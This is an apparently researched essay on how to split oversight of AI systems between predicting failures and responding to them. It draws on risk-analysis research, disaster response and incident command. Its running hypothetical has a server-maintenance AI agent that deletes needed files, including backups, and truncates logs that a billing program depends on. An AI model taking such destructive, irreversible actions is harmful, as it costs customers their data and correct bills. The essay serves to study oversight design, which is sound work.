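# Anticipating failures or responding to them: how to divide oversight between people and AI

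## What is the difference between anticipating a failure and responding to one?

Human oversight of an automated system means that people monitor it and have the knowledge and power to correct or stop it. Pilots and power-station operators have done this work for decades. The EU's AI Act requires similar oversight of AI in high-risk uses, as Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) note in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, a framework for designing such oversight. Overseers can limit damage by trying to predict failures and prevent them, or by catching failures as they happen and dealing with them. Nearly every real arrangement does both, but attention and money are limited, so its designers have to decide how to divide them between the two.

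Anticipating a failure means identifying it before it happens and acting to prevent it. Responding to a failure means detecting, containing and repairing it after it has begun. For example, a company might let an AI agent look after its servers. The agent is a program, built on a language model, that issues its own commands to install updates, restart crashed programs and delete files to free up space. To prevent failures, the company's engineers can test the agent on a copy of the servers before it starts work, forbid certain commands and require a person's approval for every large deletion. To be able to respond once the agent is running, they can watch its logs, set alarms, keep backups and keep a way to cut off its access. If the agent deletes the wrong files, somebody has to notice, stop the agent and restore the files.

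Timing matters a good deal when responding to a failure. Suppose an agent starts deleting files at 2:10, an alarm wakes an engineer at 2:40, and a scheduled clean-up will permanently overwrite the deleted files at 4:00. The half hour before the alarm is the detection delay, and 4:00 is the point of no return, so the engineer has eighty minutes to act. She can contain the failure by cutting off the agent's access, even if she doesn't know why it deleted the files. An automatic stop, such as a rule that suspends the agent after a hundred deletions in a minute, might have done the same at 2:11 while everyone was asleep. Such a rule is partly anticipation and partly response, because someone had to imagine a burst of deletions to write it, but it acts only after the failure has started.

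Engineers make backups in advance too, but they need to know less about what might go wrong. An approval rule for deletions helps only if someone has thought of bad deletions, whereas a backup also helps with a flood in the machine room and with failures nobody has thought of. Response therefore fails without preparation, but the preparation can be less specific. In *The Public Management of Risk*, Lodge gives the example of the London blackout of August 2003, when hospitals with emergency generators lost power because nobody had stored the diesel to run them.

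Improvisation is a kind of response in which the responders have no prepared procedure or knowingly change the one they have. An engineer who restores lost files from a backup by following the manual is responding but not improvising. If the backup is also lost and she rebuilds the customer records from old invoices, she is improvising. A good performance in a drill shows that a crew can follow a procedure, but it is weak evidence of what the crew would do without one.

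Different people can be responsible for anticipating failures and for responding to them. Gaube and colleagues use the term oversight architecture for the standing arrangement of people, tools and duties, which they divide into at least three layers. In real-time oversight, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In systemic oversight, developers watch results over many patients and retrain the system if its accuracy drifts. In compliance oversight, an officer enforces the law and the contracts. Retraining is both a response to past errors and a way to anticipate future ones. Gaube and colleagues also say that overseers at every layer need enough understanding to see that something is wrong and enough control to change it; someone with responsibility but no control provides only an illusion of oversight.

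### How new is a new failure?

Strictly speaking, a novel failure is one that the system's designers and operators did not describe in advance and have no procedure for. People often use "novel" more loosely, so it helps to distinguish three degrees of novelty.

The mildest case is a known failure in a new place, which isn't novel by the strict definition. Every administrator knows that a server stops working properly when its disk fills up. If the company adds a server and forgets to connect it to the disk alarm, a full disk will surprise the people on duty, but they will recognise the problem at once and the usual remedy will work.

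Engineers can also foresee a class of failure without foreseeing the particular instance. Suppose their list of risks includes "the agent deletes data that we need". The agent, told to cut storage costs, finds two identical sets of files and deletes one, which is the backup. The engineers anticipated that the agent might delete needed data, but not that it would happen this way, and their standard remedy of restoring the backup can't work because the backup is what the agent deleted.

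Finally, there are failures that nobody had described. Suppose the agent shortens the servers' activity logs to save space, and a billing program written years earlier charges customers by counting lines in those logs. Each practice is harmless alone, but together they produce a month of wrong invoices, even though neither component has broken. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* (PRA is probabilistic risk assessment, the calculation of how likely various chains of failure are) uses "unexampled events" for rare, unlucky combinations of this kind, which lead to accidents even in systems that engineers have tested and analysed well.

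Hardly anything is new at every level of description, though. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* gives the example of Venice during the Black Death. The Venetians did not know about bacteria, but they knew that something was spreading the disease. A threat is completely unknown only if there is no information about it, and then nobody can predict it or prepare for it. Likewise, the wrong invoices are unforeseen as an interaction between log files and billing, but foreseen as "a software fault that costs customers money". Anyone who wants to measure how well people predict novel failures has to fix the level of detail first, because a vague enough list of risks covers every failure.

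### Wildavsky's case for resilience

Probably the best-known argument for leaning towards response comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, who was writing about public policy rather than machines. In *Searching for Safety* (1988), he argued that societies usually do better by learning from errors and recovering than by trying to prevent every harm. His chapter *Anticipation versus resilience* contains the definitions that later writers quote. Anticipation is "a mode of control by a central mind", which tries to predict and prevent dangers before they do damage. Resilience is the capacity to cope with unanticipated dangers once they have appeared, "learning to bounce back". Banning a suspect drug is an example of anticipation, while a drug industry that can quickly develop treatments for new diseases is a source of resilience. Resilience is broader than response because it includes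 what people learn from a failure as well as how they handle it.

Wildavsky and Wildavsky argue in their encyclopedia article *Risk and Safety* that to prevent a harm, a regulator needs to know what kind of harm is coming, how probable it is, and what remedy will stop it without making matters worse. They call these demands "large, often impossibly so". A regulator who guesses wrong has less money left to deal with the harm that does occur. Resilience, which means responding to harms once they appear, requires much less foresight but many more general resources, such as wealth, knowledge, communications and organisational capacity, which people can use on problems they did not expect.

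Anticipation is therefore the better strategy when knowledge is good, and Wildavsky accepted this. He called resilience the inferior strategy only when people know what will happen, when, how and how much, and act accordingly. The filling disk meets these conditions because its free space shrinks at a steady rate, an engineer can calculate when it will run out, and a bigger disk fixes the problem. The interaction between the logs and the billing program meets none of them. Wildavsky also agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm, and harm that nobody can undo is the obvious difficulty for any strategy that relies on recovery.

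Wildavsky also argued that organisations can hardly become resilient without experience of coping with adversity. According to *Carrying the Fire*, an essay on his book, he drew on the ecologist C. S. Holling, who found that populations in harsh, variable climates absorbed shocks better than those in mild, stable ones. If that carries over to organisations, successful prevention deprives them of practice at recovering. For example, if a company's approval rules catch every mistake for two years, its engineers will never have had to rebuild a server under pressure.

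It is less clear how far this applies to an AI agent. Wildavsky was thinking of whole societies, in which many people and firms try things separately and learn from each other's small failures. The company in the example has one set of servers, and if it loses its customers' data, they may not care that other companies learn from the failure. Lodge, writing about governments, doubts that any single strategy for managing risk is enough, because each has characteristic blind spots, and recommends that decision-makers debate several. *Risk and resilience for unknown, unquantifiable, systemic, and unlikely/catastrophic threats* also disputes the preference for resilience and treats anticipation and resilience as comparably suitable. Even if Wildavsky was right about societies, he was comparing strategies, and a society can be resilient because it is rich and has spare capacity, even if the individual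 on duty is not good at improvising.

### The Fitts list and its critics

The claim that improvising is a job for people comes instead from air traffic control. Ten psychologists advised the American authorities on which parts of a future control system should be automatic. Their report, *Human Engineering for an Effective Air-Navigation and Traffic-Control System* (Fitts, Henneman and colleagues, 1951), includes a comparison that engineers now call the Fitts list, after the report's editor, Paul Fitts.

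| People surpassed the machines of 1951 at | Machines surpassed people at |
|---|---|
| detecting very faint light or sound | reacting quickly and applying force smoothly |
| perceiving patterns | repetitive, routine work |
| improvising and using flexible procedures | storing information briefly, then erasing it |
| remembering a great deal and recalling what is relevant | deductive reasoning, including calculation |
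| inductive reasoning | doing many things at once |
| exercising judgment | |

Explaining the entry on improvisation, Fitts and colleagues wrote that a machine will attempt only as many kinds of solution as its designer planned for, while a person faced with a hard problem may try many, including some that nobody planned. They added that an experienced controller can handle a new kind of emergency by drawing on similar ones. They concluded that people give a system some protection against complete breakdown.

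Fitts and colleagues wrote that some of their statements were little better than informed opinion, and that nobody could foresee what machines would later be able to do. Their evidence that people cope better than machines with overload was an anecdote about telephones. Automatic exchanges had broken down completely in disasters, and informed observers believed that human switchboard operators would have got at least some of the calls through. Fitts and colleagues called the generalisation "highly problematical" and proposed to test it against records from wartime, floods and power failures. Such data were slow to arrive. Looking back over this research, Jamieson and Skraaning cite a complaint from 1985, more than three decades later, that methods for dividing work between people and machines still depended on measurements of human performance that had yet to be collected.

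The 1951 report also contains a warning that is hard to reconcile with the list. It describes people as poor monitors, prone to boredom and inattention, and advises great caution in assuming that a person could watch an automatic system and take over when it broke down. To decide sensibly in an emergency, a controller must already understand what the traffic is doing and what it was doing shortly before. The person relied on for flexibility may therefore not have been following the system closely enough to step in. The report favours having people do the work while machines check them for dangerous mistakes.

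Lists of this type later acquired the nickname MABA-MABA, for "men are better at, machines are better at". *The ironies of human factors* (2025) criticizes the whole approach for trying to make people perform more reliably, like the machines beside them. Fitts himself wrote in 1962 that he had fallen into a trap by trying to make a list. The main objection, made by Dekker and Woods (2002) in *MABA-MABA or Abracadabra*, is that dividing tasks by comparing abilities wrongly assumes a machine can take over one part of the work without changing the rest. They argue that automation transforms what people do and forces them to adapt their skills and routines, so the designer's comparison no longer describes the abilities of the person left with the remaining tasks.

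The server agent shows how this might happen. Before the company installed it, the engineers restarted crashed programs several times a week, which taught them which programs depended on which. Now the agent handles those crashes, so the engineers see only the harder failures it can't fix, and their knowledge of the servers is less up to date. A designer who listed improvisation as a job for people was thinking of the engineers as they were before the agent was installed.

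Dekker and Woods would replace the question of who does what with the question of how to make people and machines "get along together". That is a fair correction, but somebody still has to decide whether the agent may delete files without approval, and who gets the call at 2:40. Their objection does show that evidence about human improvisers has to come from people who work alongside automation, as overseers of AI will. Machines have also changed. A program that composes its own commands can attempt solutions that its designers never listed, which Fitts and colleagues said machines could not do.

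### Three claims to test separately

The proposal that people should concentrate on responding to AI failures, and spend less effort on predicting them, rests on three claims that are easy to run together:

1. People predict novel failures badly.
2. People respond to novel failures better than they predict them.
3. People respond to novel failures better than machines do.

Any of these claims could be true without the next. People might be bad at predicting failures and just as bad at responding to them, or they might respond much better than they predict and still do worse than a machine. Suppose that out of a hundred novel failures, people would foresee 10 and contain 40, while an AI system would foresee 20 and contain 90. The first two claims would hold, but the third would be false. People would contain four times as many failures as they foresee, but the AI system would contain four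 and a half times as many as it foresees. People's comparative advantage, the task at which they are relatively less far behind, would then be prediction, even though they are bad at it.

The second claim is also hard to test, because the evidence on its two sides comes from different kinds of study. Researchers can score predictions that were recorded beforehand. For example, a team lists the failures it expects from a new system, and a year later someone compares the list with what went wrong, counting the hits, misses and false alarms. If a prediction leads to a successful precaution, the failure that would have confirmed it doesn't happen. Still, the team can't revise its list once it knows the outcome.

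Researchers can study a response only after something has failed, and the failures they see are an unrepresentative sample. Prevention missed all of them, and most were serious enough to prompt an inquiry. Disasters and dramatic rescues are therefore well documented, while there is little record of the engineer who notices something strange and fixes it in five minutes. Success is also measured differently, because a prediction is right or wrong, while a response may save most of the files, or save all of them a day late.

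Responders have another advantage, unrelated to talent. The failure has already happened by the time they start work, so they know roughly where to look. The engineer at 2:40 has to deal with one server problem, which should be easier than picking it out months earlier from thousands of possibilities. It is more useful to compare how much harm an hour of prediction prevents with how much an hour of preparing to respond would prevent before the point of no return.

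An experiment could in principle measure anticipation and response on the same failures. One group would list what might go wrong with a system, the experimenters would cause a set of failures, and another group would try to repair them. But the experimenters can only cause failures they have thought of. It is worth testing failures that are new to the participants, but examples of failures that nobody had described can only come from systems in real use.

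## How well do people predict failures that have never happened?

To predict failures, engineers usually use methods for dividing a system into parts and asking what could go wrong with each, rather than relying on imagination alone. These methods produce written lists and numbers, so researchers can check what people leave out.

### Fault trees and missing branches

An engineer draws a fault tree by writing the accident at the top of the page and working backwards. She asks what could cause it, then what could cause each of those events, until she reaches events simple enough for her to estimate their probabilities. At an "or" junction, any one of the events below is enough to cause the event above, so their probabilities roughly add up if they are rare. At an "and" junction, all the events below must happen, so their probabilities multiply if they are independent.

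Take the company whose AI agent looks after its servers. Its engineers want to know how likely the company is to lose its customer records for good in a given year, which will happen only if the working copy disappears and the backup turns out to be useless. With invented numbers, their tree might look like this:

- The company loses the records for good: 10% × 5% = 0.5%
  - The working copy disappears: 6% + 4% = 10%
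    - The agent deletes it: 6%
    - The disk fails: 4%
  - The backup is useless: 4% + 1% = 5%
    - The backup program has stopped without anyone noticing: 4%
    - The backup file is corrupt: 1%

A risk of 0.5% a year means one loss in 200 years. But if the engineers have overlooked that the agent can also reach the backup, and there is a 2% chance each year that it will delete both copies at once, the true risk is about 2.5%, or one loss in 40 years. The missing event is half as likely as a disk failure, yet it accounts for four-fifths of the risk because it destroys both copies without a second failure. Leaving out a cause can only make the total too low, whereas a wrong probability can make it too high or too low.

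In what engineers call a common-mode failure, one event disables several supposedly independent safeguards. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the example of Browns Ferry, a nuclear power station in Alabama. The control cables of several safety systems ran close together, and a single fire damaged all five emergency core cooling systems.

A probabilistic risk assessment combines many such calculations. Along with fault trees, it uses event trees, which run forwards from a disturbance such as a burst pipe. The analyst considers whether each safeguard in turn works or fails, multiplies the probabilities along each path and estimates the resulting damage. In his guide to controversies about risk, in *Risk*, Fischhoff writes that engineers commonly use fault trees to organise their thinking and coordinate design work, and only sometimes to estimate a plant's overall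 risk. He calls the resulting numbers "typically quite imprecise".

### The car that wouldn't start

In an experiment published in 1978, Slovic and colleagues tested whether people notice when a chart of possible causes is incomplete. They showed students a chart of the reasons why a car might fail to start. The full chart had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh, "all other problems". Some students saw a chart with three of the six main branches removed. Every student had to imagine 100 trips delayed by a car that wouldn't start and divide them among the branches on their chart.

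Students with a pruned chart should have moved the missing causes into "other". Those who saw the full chart attributed 39% of the delays to starting, ignition and mischief, and 7.8% to "other", so students whose chart lacked those three branches should have attributed about 47% to "other". The experimenters later repeated this version with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years' experience.

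| Who, and which branches were missing | "Other", full chart | "Other", pruned chart | "Other", if people had allowed for the missing branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students: starting, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| Students: battery, fuel, engine | 7.8% | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| Mechanics: starting, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 21.5% | 44.1% |

The mechanics accounted for about two-fifths of the missing share, while students with the same pruned chart accounted for about a sixth. Slovic and colleagues summed up the result as "out of sight, out of mind" and judged the mechanics almost as insensitive to the omissions as the students. That seems to understate the difference, though only 29 mechanics took part. A later study, *Ease of Recall vs Recalled Evidence in Judgment*, also found that people who knew more about the subject were less biased but still didn't allow fully for what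 was missing.

The experiment tested whether people notice gaps in someone else's list, which is different from making their own. It also used a very familiar failure, a car that won't start. Still, a manager who approves a hazard analysis is in much the same position as the students, and people who don't notice that a flat battery is missing from a list would probably do no better with failures they have never encountered. In a second study, people who saw a chart with some causes removed also thought that cars failed to start less often overall. An incomplete list may therefore make a system look safer to its readers.

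One likely reason is that people judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, which psychologists call the availability heuristic. This works well for frequent events but badly for events that haven't happened yet. Slovic and colleagues quote 1962 research by Robert Kates on people living on flood plains, who treated the worst flood they had recently experienced as the worst they needed to worry about. Kates attributed much of the difficulty in improving flood control to people's inability to imagine floods that had never occurred.

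### Two teams, two lists

Failure mode and effects analysis starts with the parts of a process and works forward to the harm their failure could cause. A team draws a flowchart of the process and lists the ways each step could fail, with causes and effects. It then scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and detectability, multiplies the three scores into a "risk priority number", and recommends ways to reduce the risks. Aerospace and car manufacturers used the method long before hospitals took it up in the 1990s.

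In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl, Franklin and Barber (2012) examined the work of two teams at two hospitals in the same English NHS trust. Both teams analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor the antibiotics vancomycin and gentamicin, and they described the main steps similarly. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists.

The overlap gives a rough idea of how many failures both teams missed. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a pond the same way, by tagging one catch and seeing what share of a second catch has tags. The second team found 17 of the first team's 50 failures, or about a third. If it found the same share of all failures, the total would be about 147, of which the two teams together listed 83. The real total may well be higher, because this estimate assumes that all failures are equally easy to spot, and both teams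 would have found the obvious ones. But if the teams described the same failure at different levels of detail, the overlap would be undercounted and the estimate would be too high.

Shebl and colleagues also compared the teams' lists with 22 relevant incidents that hospital staff had reported between 2006 and 2009. Thirteen were of types that the teams had listed. Seven of the other nine were missed doses, the most commonly reported failure, which neither team had thought of. The incidents came before the analysis, so this wasn't a test of prediction. That arguably makes the result more worrying, because the teams overlooked something that was already happening in their own hospitals.

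That mistake is easy to correct. Shebl and colleagues conclude that teams need sources beyond their own experience, and the team would have found the missed doses in the incident reports. No such reports exist for a novel failure. A reviewer who didn't work on the analysis can help in that case, and one consultant who read the finished version pointed out that it left out checking for allergies and recording the patient's weight and age. But the researchers asked 56 health professionals for comments and received only three replies.

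The scores also weren't much help in deciding which failures to deal with first. How often the teams expected a failure had little to do with how often staff reported it. The teams expected most failures to recur at least monthly, whereas staff who reported similar incidents mostly expected them about once a year. Staff don't report everything, so the teams' estimates may have been more accurate than this comparison suggests. Multiplying the scores to get a priority number is also a problem, because a severity of 8 isn't twice as bad as a severity of 4 in any measurable sense. A failure that scores 3 for severity and 8 and 8 on the other two scales gets the same priority number, 192, as one that scores 8 for severity and 3 and 8 on the others. Raising the severity by one point increases the first number to 256 but the second only to 216.

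### What did people foresee before Three Mile Island?

The American nuclear industry allows a proper comparison because the analysis came before the accident. In 1975 a committee under Norman Rasmussen published the Reactor Safety Study, which used fault trees and event trees to estimate the probability and consequences of serious accidents at large reactors. Four years later, part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania.

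The accident began when the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped. A relief valve opened to let off pressure and then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours. Because of a misleading instrument reading, the operators believed the reactor held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling. Slovic and colleagues attribute the operators' repeated misdiagnoses to poor training and poor control room design. They use the accident to illustrate how experts overlook the effects of human error on technical systems.

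*Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* distinguishes three kinds of unprecedented events. Some are events that nobody ever thought of. Others arise from a combination of seemingly unrelated events and practices, and the essay includes Three Mile Island among these. The third kind are events that somebody thought of but dismissed as too improbable.

Much of the Three Mile Island accident, however, belongs with the third kind. The Reactor Safety Study had found that small leaks were a greater danger than the large pipe breaks regulators had concentrated on. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, and the operators also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power and suffered no damage. More than a year before Three Mile Island, an engineer at the manufacturer warned colleagues in writing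 that the same events at full power could have uncovered the core. The warning did not lead to new instructions for the operators at Three Mile Island before the accident.

The failure was therefore new to the people in the control room but not to the industry. Someone had imagined most of it, but the organisation didn't act on what he wrote. Nobody had described the full sequence, including how long the operators would go on misreading the situation. Still, on a strict definition of novelty the accident hardly counts as new, so it is weak evidence that people can't imagine such failures.

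Overlooked hazards and overconfidence need different remedies. Slovic and colleagues say that DDT came into widespread use before scientists had even considered that it might have side effects, and only more research or more imagination could have helped with that. By contrast, about one new dam in 300 failed when its reservoir first filled, yet engineers typically didn't calculate a probability of failure for new dams. After Idaho's Teton Dam collapsed in 1976, a congressional committee blamed the engineers' unwarranted confidence that they had solved the problems that arose during construction. Those engineers needed a reason to doubt their own judgment more than they needed a better list of hazards.

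Experts are also often too sure of their numbers. In 1978 a review committee reported that the Reactor Safety Study had understated its margins of error, though the committee couldn't say by how much. In a separate test, two researchers asked seven internationally known engineers to predict how high an embankment could rise before the clay beneath it gave way, and to give a range that had a 50% chance of containing the answer. None of the seven ranges contained it. If the engineers had judged their uncertainty correctly and independently, the chance of all seven missing would have been 1 in 128. People will inevitably miss some failures, but those who underestimate how many they miss will stop looking too soon and spend too little on backups.

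### Why past failures look predictable

Hindsight bias is a reason to be careful with the Davis-Besse warning, which now looks like an obvious clue. People who know how something turned out tend to think the outcome was more likely all along, and that they would have expected it.

*Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003), a reprint of a 1975 paper, describes the classic experiments. Participants read a short account of an event they were unlikely to know about, such as a war in 1814 between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal, and estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. Some weren't told how the event ended, while others read a final sentence that presented one of the outcomes as true, though for most of them it was false. Readers who weren't told the ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those told that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory,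 the estimates were 21% and 38%. Across 24 such comparisons, covering various events and outcomes, readers always gave an outcome a higher probability when told it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

The participants were largely unaware of the effect. When Fischhoff told a new group to answer as if they didn't know the ending, they still overestimated how likely they would have thought that ending was. The supposed ending also changed which facts seemed important. One sentence in the account said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Readers who believed the British had won thought this highly relevant, much more so than readers who believed the Gurkhas had won.

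Accident investigators are in the same position as the readers who knew the ending. They will find the memo that described the accident and give it more weight than the memos about accidents that never happened. To judge how badly the reactor's manufacturer went wrong, they would need to see the other warnings its engineers wrote in those years and how many described failures that never occurred. Without that information, the earlier analysts look more careless than they were, and people who read the investigators' report become too confident that they can spot the next failure.

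### Does it help to imagine that the failure has already happened?

The psychologist Gary Klein proposed the "premortem", an exercise that uses hindsight before a project starts. A leader describes the plan to the team, then announces that it has failed spectacularly. Each member writes down every reason they can think of for the failure, including reasons they might normally keep quiet about out of politeness. They read these out in turn, and the project manager uses the list to strengthen the plan.

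Klein supported the idea with a 1989 experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. He wrote in the *Harvard Business Review* in 2007 that it had shown a 30% increase in people's ability to "correctly identify reasons for future outcomes". *The premortem*, a review of the evidence for the technique, points out that people who imagined that an event had certainly happened produced about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might happen. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not assess whether the reasons were any good, and Klein added the word "correctly" himself. Even if all the extra reasons had been good, a 30% gain would have raised each hospital team's count from 50 failures to 65, still short of the 83 that the two teams found together.

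Several later experiments measured confidence instead. In one, 178 students assessed a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak, and a premortem lowered their confidence in it about twice as much as listing its pros and cons did. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, found a similar drop among students who assessed a university's response to a security breach. Planners tend to be overconfident, so lower confidence is probably useful, but a team can lose confidence in a plan without identifying what will go wrong with it.

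The best evidence that premortems improve the list of risks a team produces comes from a 2016 experiment by Gallop and Bischoff, which *The premortem* also describes. They gave 101 experienced programme managers and engineers, in teams of four to six, a plan to add a new kind of fuse to a torpedo. Each team had 45 minutes to identify risks and recommend changes to the plan, using either a premortem or ordinary brainstorming. A panel of senior academics scored the risks without knowing which technique had produced them. The premortem teams found more risks that were both original and plausible, and they were better at identifying the serious surprises that planners had missed in the real project behind the scenario. The experiment comes close to testing how well people predict unforeseen failures, but it used only one scenario.

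Listing more possible failures helps only if people act on the list, and at Three Mile Island people foresaw the problem but carried on. *Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports four studies in which 2,345 participants predicted sports results, set health goals or solved anagrams. Premortems reduced overconfidence, but they also led people to blame their imagined failures on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and made no difference to whether they took action to improve their results. *Premortems in Game Development Teams* (Roose, Lehman and Veinott, 2023) followed ten teams through a year-long project. The teams came up with 17.8 reasons for failure on average and often mentioned that their game was too complex, but few of them simplified it.

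### The failures that prevention removed

Accident records understate how well people anticipate failures, because they omit the failures people prevented. Suppose a system could fail in 100 ways, and its engineers foresee and fix 90 of them. Every accident that then happens will come from the ten they missed, so someone who studies only the accidents will conclude that the engineers foresaw nothing, when in fact they foresaw 90% of the possible failures.

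As prevention improves, the remaining failures will look stranger. *Unexampled Events, Resilience, and PRA* draws on the software engineer Herb Hecht, who observed that in well-tested programs, rarely used code fails more often than code that runs all the time. Testing has already removed the common faults, so the remaining failures tend to be more severe and to come from rare conditions, often several at once. Woody Epstein, who wrote the essay, believes the same is true of process plants and nuclear facilities. If so, a series of baffling accidents may mean that engineers have already dealt with the ordinary ones.

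This objection doesn't apply to the car experiment or the hospital lists, because they don't depend on accidents. They show that people leave out a lot and often don't notice. But they don't show how much harm the listed items would have done if nobody had written them down, and the hospital teams did list the types of failure behind 13 of the 22 reported incidents.

An incomplete analysis may also help people respond to a failure. Fischhoff suggests that a fault tree can help an outsider, such as a reporter, see where an unfolding incident is heading. Epstein argues that building and questioning the model matters more than the numbers it produces, and that organisations should do this several times so that their people can cope better with events the model leaves out. He offers no data for this, and he says the nuclear industry often does the opposite. Its risk models have grown too large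 for anyone to review, and they direct attention to known disturbances and the procedures for them.

Any such benefit probably depends on who does the analysis. If the engineer who gets the call at 2:40 helped to draw the server company's fault tree, she will already know that losing the records takes two failures, and she can check that the backup is safe before she tries to work out what the agent has done. She won't have learned this if a consultant drew the tree and filed it.

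## How well do people improvise in disasters, and what does incident command add?

Most of what researchers know about improvising under pressure comes from disasters. Fires, floods and bombings regularly put people in situations their plans don't cover, and the inquiries afterwards record what they did. Responders rarely work alone, so the outcome depends on how they organise as well as how well they improvise. In the United States they usually use the Incident Command System, which Californian fire services designed in the 1970s. Technology companies have since adapted it for computer outages.

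### How incident command works

In 1970, wildfires in California killed 16 people and destroyed 885 homes. The fires crossed from one fire service's territory into another's, and crews from different services had no common vocabulary, radio system or management methods (Moynihan, *From Forest Fires to Hurricane Katrina*, 2007). They often worked at cross-purposes. The state's firefighting agencies then designed a system to make clear who was in charge.

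Incident command divides the work into five functions. Command sets the objectives and directs the whole response, operations does the tactical work, planning gathers information and writes the next action plan, logistics supplies people and equipment, and finance tracks the money. At a kitchen fire, the officer on the first fire engine can perform all five functions herself. If the fire spreads to a warehouse next door, she appoints someone to run operations, then someone to run logistics and find more water and crews, and fills other posts as needed. As the incident winds down, she dissolves these posts.

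Each supervisor also has a limited span of control, the number of people or groups who report to them. In the Australian version it should not exceed five groups, according to *Emergency Incident Management*, Dwyer and Owen's survey of emergency workers in Australia and New Zealand. A commander can therefore direct five crews in person, 25 crews through one layer of supervisors, or 125 through two. But with each added layer, news from a crew has to pass through more people before it reaches the commander. During the Victorian bushfires of 2006–07, a ten-week effort involved more than 20,500 people, with seven incident management teams, two regional centres and a state centre above them.

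If several agencies share responsibility, their leaders can form a unified command and agree on one set of objectives. A better qualified officer who arrives later may take command after a briefing from the current commander, but doesn't have to. After hijackers flew an airliner into the Pentagon on 11 September 2001, James Schwartz, assistant chief of the county fire department, took command within minutes. His chief, Edward Plaugher, arrived shortly afterwards and left him in charge because Schwartz had managed incidents more recently.

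All these rules concern who decides and how people communicate, and they leave open what to do about the fire. Responders have to learn them beforehand, but the rules are useful even when nobody predicted the particular failure. In that respect, incident command is more like a backup than an approval rule.

### Freedom to improvise within strict roles

In a 2001 study of how a large American county fire department used incident command, Gregory Bigley and Karlene Roberts concluded that a thoroughly bureaucratic system could produce very flexible organisations. Their study is the best-known evidence against critics who think a chain of command with fixed roles suits only routine work, not situations that nobody planned for.

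Bigley and Roberts credited three things. Officers could restructure the organisation during an incident, moving people between roles and letting whoever knew most about a problem decide what to do, whatever their rank. The department let crews depart from standard tools, rules and routines within limits. Officers also worked to keep a shared, current picture of the incident, so that anyone who changed what they were doing could see how it would affect everyone else.

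Limits on improvisation matter because it makes a crew harder for other crews to predict. Firefighters who break a window to get in faster may feed air to the fire while colleagues are still inside. After large fires in southern California in 2003, firefighters interviewed for a US Forest Service review distinguished between "independent action", which served the leader's known intentions when central command wasn't working, and "freelancing", which ignored a working command. Moynihan reports that even independent action worried incident commanders. They were concerned about losing accountability, and about crews who had acted alone and then didn't want to rejoin a command they felt had failed them.

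Those crews often had little choice, because the fires moved faster than the organisation could grow. The Laguna fire of 1993 burned an average of 45 acres a minute over its first six hours. Incident commanders normally write a plan for the next 24 hours, but in the 2003 fires plans rarely stayed valid for more than six. In the Cedar fire that year, plans became obsolete before San Diego's fire department had set up a command structure to carry them out. By contrast, Moynihan found that responders to an animal disease outbreak that lasted more than a year had time to recover from a disorganised start and learn to work together. Incident command seems to add most when the emergency lasts long enough for people to build the organisation.

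It is less clear how well the system performs on average. Most of the 579 people who answered Dwyer and Owen's survey were satisfied with the overall arrangements and reporting lines, but less happy with communication. The respondents work within the system, and some were recalling events from years earlier, so their opinions can't show whether another arrangement would have put out fires sooner. Dwyer and Owen also cite a study of Texan emergency centres during Hurricane Rita in 2005, which concluded that the centres' use of incident command "left much to be desired".

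### What New York improvised after 11 September

The attacks on the World Trade Center destroyed New York's emergency operations centre, where agencies coordinated the city's response to disasters. The centre was in a neighbouring building, 7 World Trade Center. Staff evacuated the building in the morning, and it collapsed in the afternoon. Within about three days the city had a large replacement working on Pier 92, a passenger ship terminal on the Hudson.

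Nobody had a procedure for losing the centre during the disaster it was meant to manage, so replacing it was an improvisation. But the city had already arranged to use the pier for an exercise on 12 September simulating a biological attack. The staff had also survived, and they knew which agencies needed to be in the room. Kendra and Wachtendorf, in *Creativity in Emergency Response to the World Trade Center Disaster*, treat creativity as something organisations do as well as an individual talent. They also call planning and preparedness the "backbone" of disaster response, and the replacement centre depended on both.

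People also improvised, at a slower pace, while clearing the World Trade Center site. *Innovation in Demolition* (Hendela and Mendonça, 2004) describes how a temporary organisation of city officials, construction companies and structural engineers removed 1.6 million tons of material, inventing its procedures and management structure as it worked. In October a contractor wanted to put a crane above a subway tunnel that had been weakened by buckled columns and steel beams from the towers. The crane would press on the tunnel with about 2,000 pounds per square foot. The wall holding back the Hudson was nearby, and if it had failed, water could have poured through the rail tunnels to New Jersey and back into the New York subway.

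The engineers met on 29 October. On 1 November they inspected the tunnel and measured every beam with a tape measure, allowing an eighth of an inch for paint. They finished their study two days later, and by 7 November they had designed timber supports for the tunnel and a timber mat to spread the crane's weight. They took the beams' initial load capacities from standard references. The crews built the crane's access road partly from the debris of the towers and deliberately crushed the parts of the tunnel they couldn't save.

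No manual covered this job, but much of the work was ordinary engineering in an unfamiliar place. The job also took nine days, which gave the engineers time to check their calculations before anyone moved the crane. Subway service resumed in September 2002, two years earlier than first estimated, partly because the city ran trains past the ruined station instead of reopening it. Hendela and Mendonça call it remarkable that the whole clearance finished early, under budget and without any serious injury. However, thousands of people who worked at the site later developed illnesses linked to the dust.

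### Why the response to Hurricane Katrina failed

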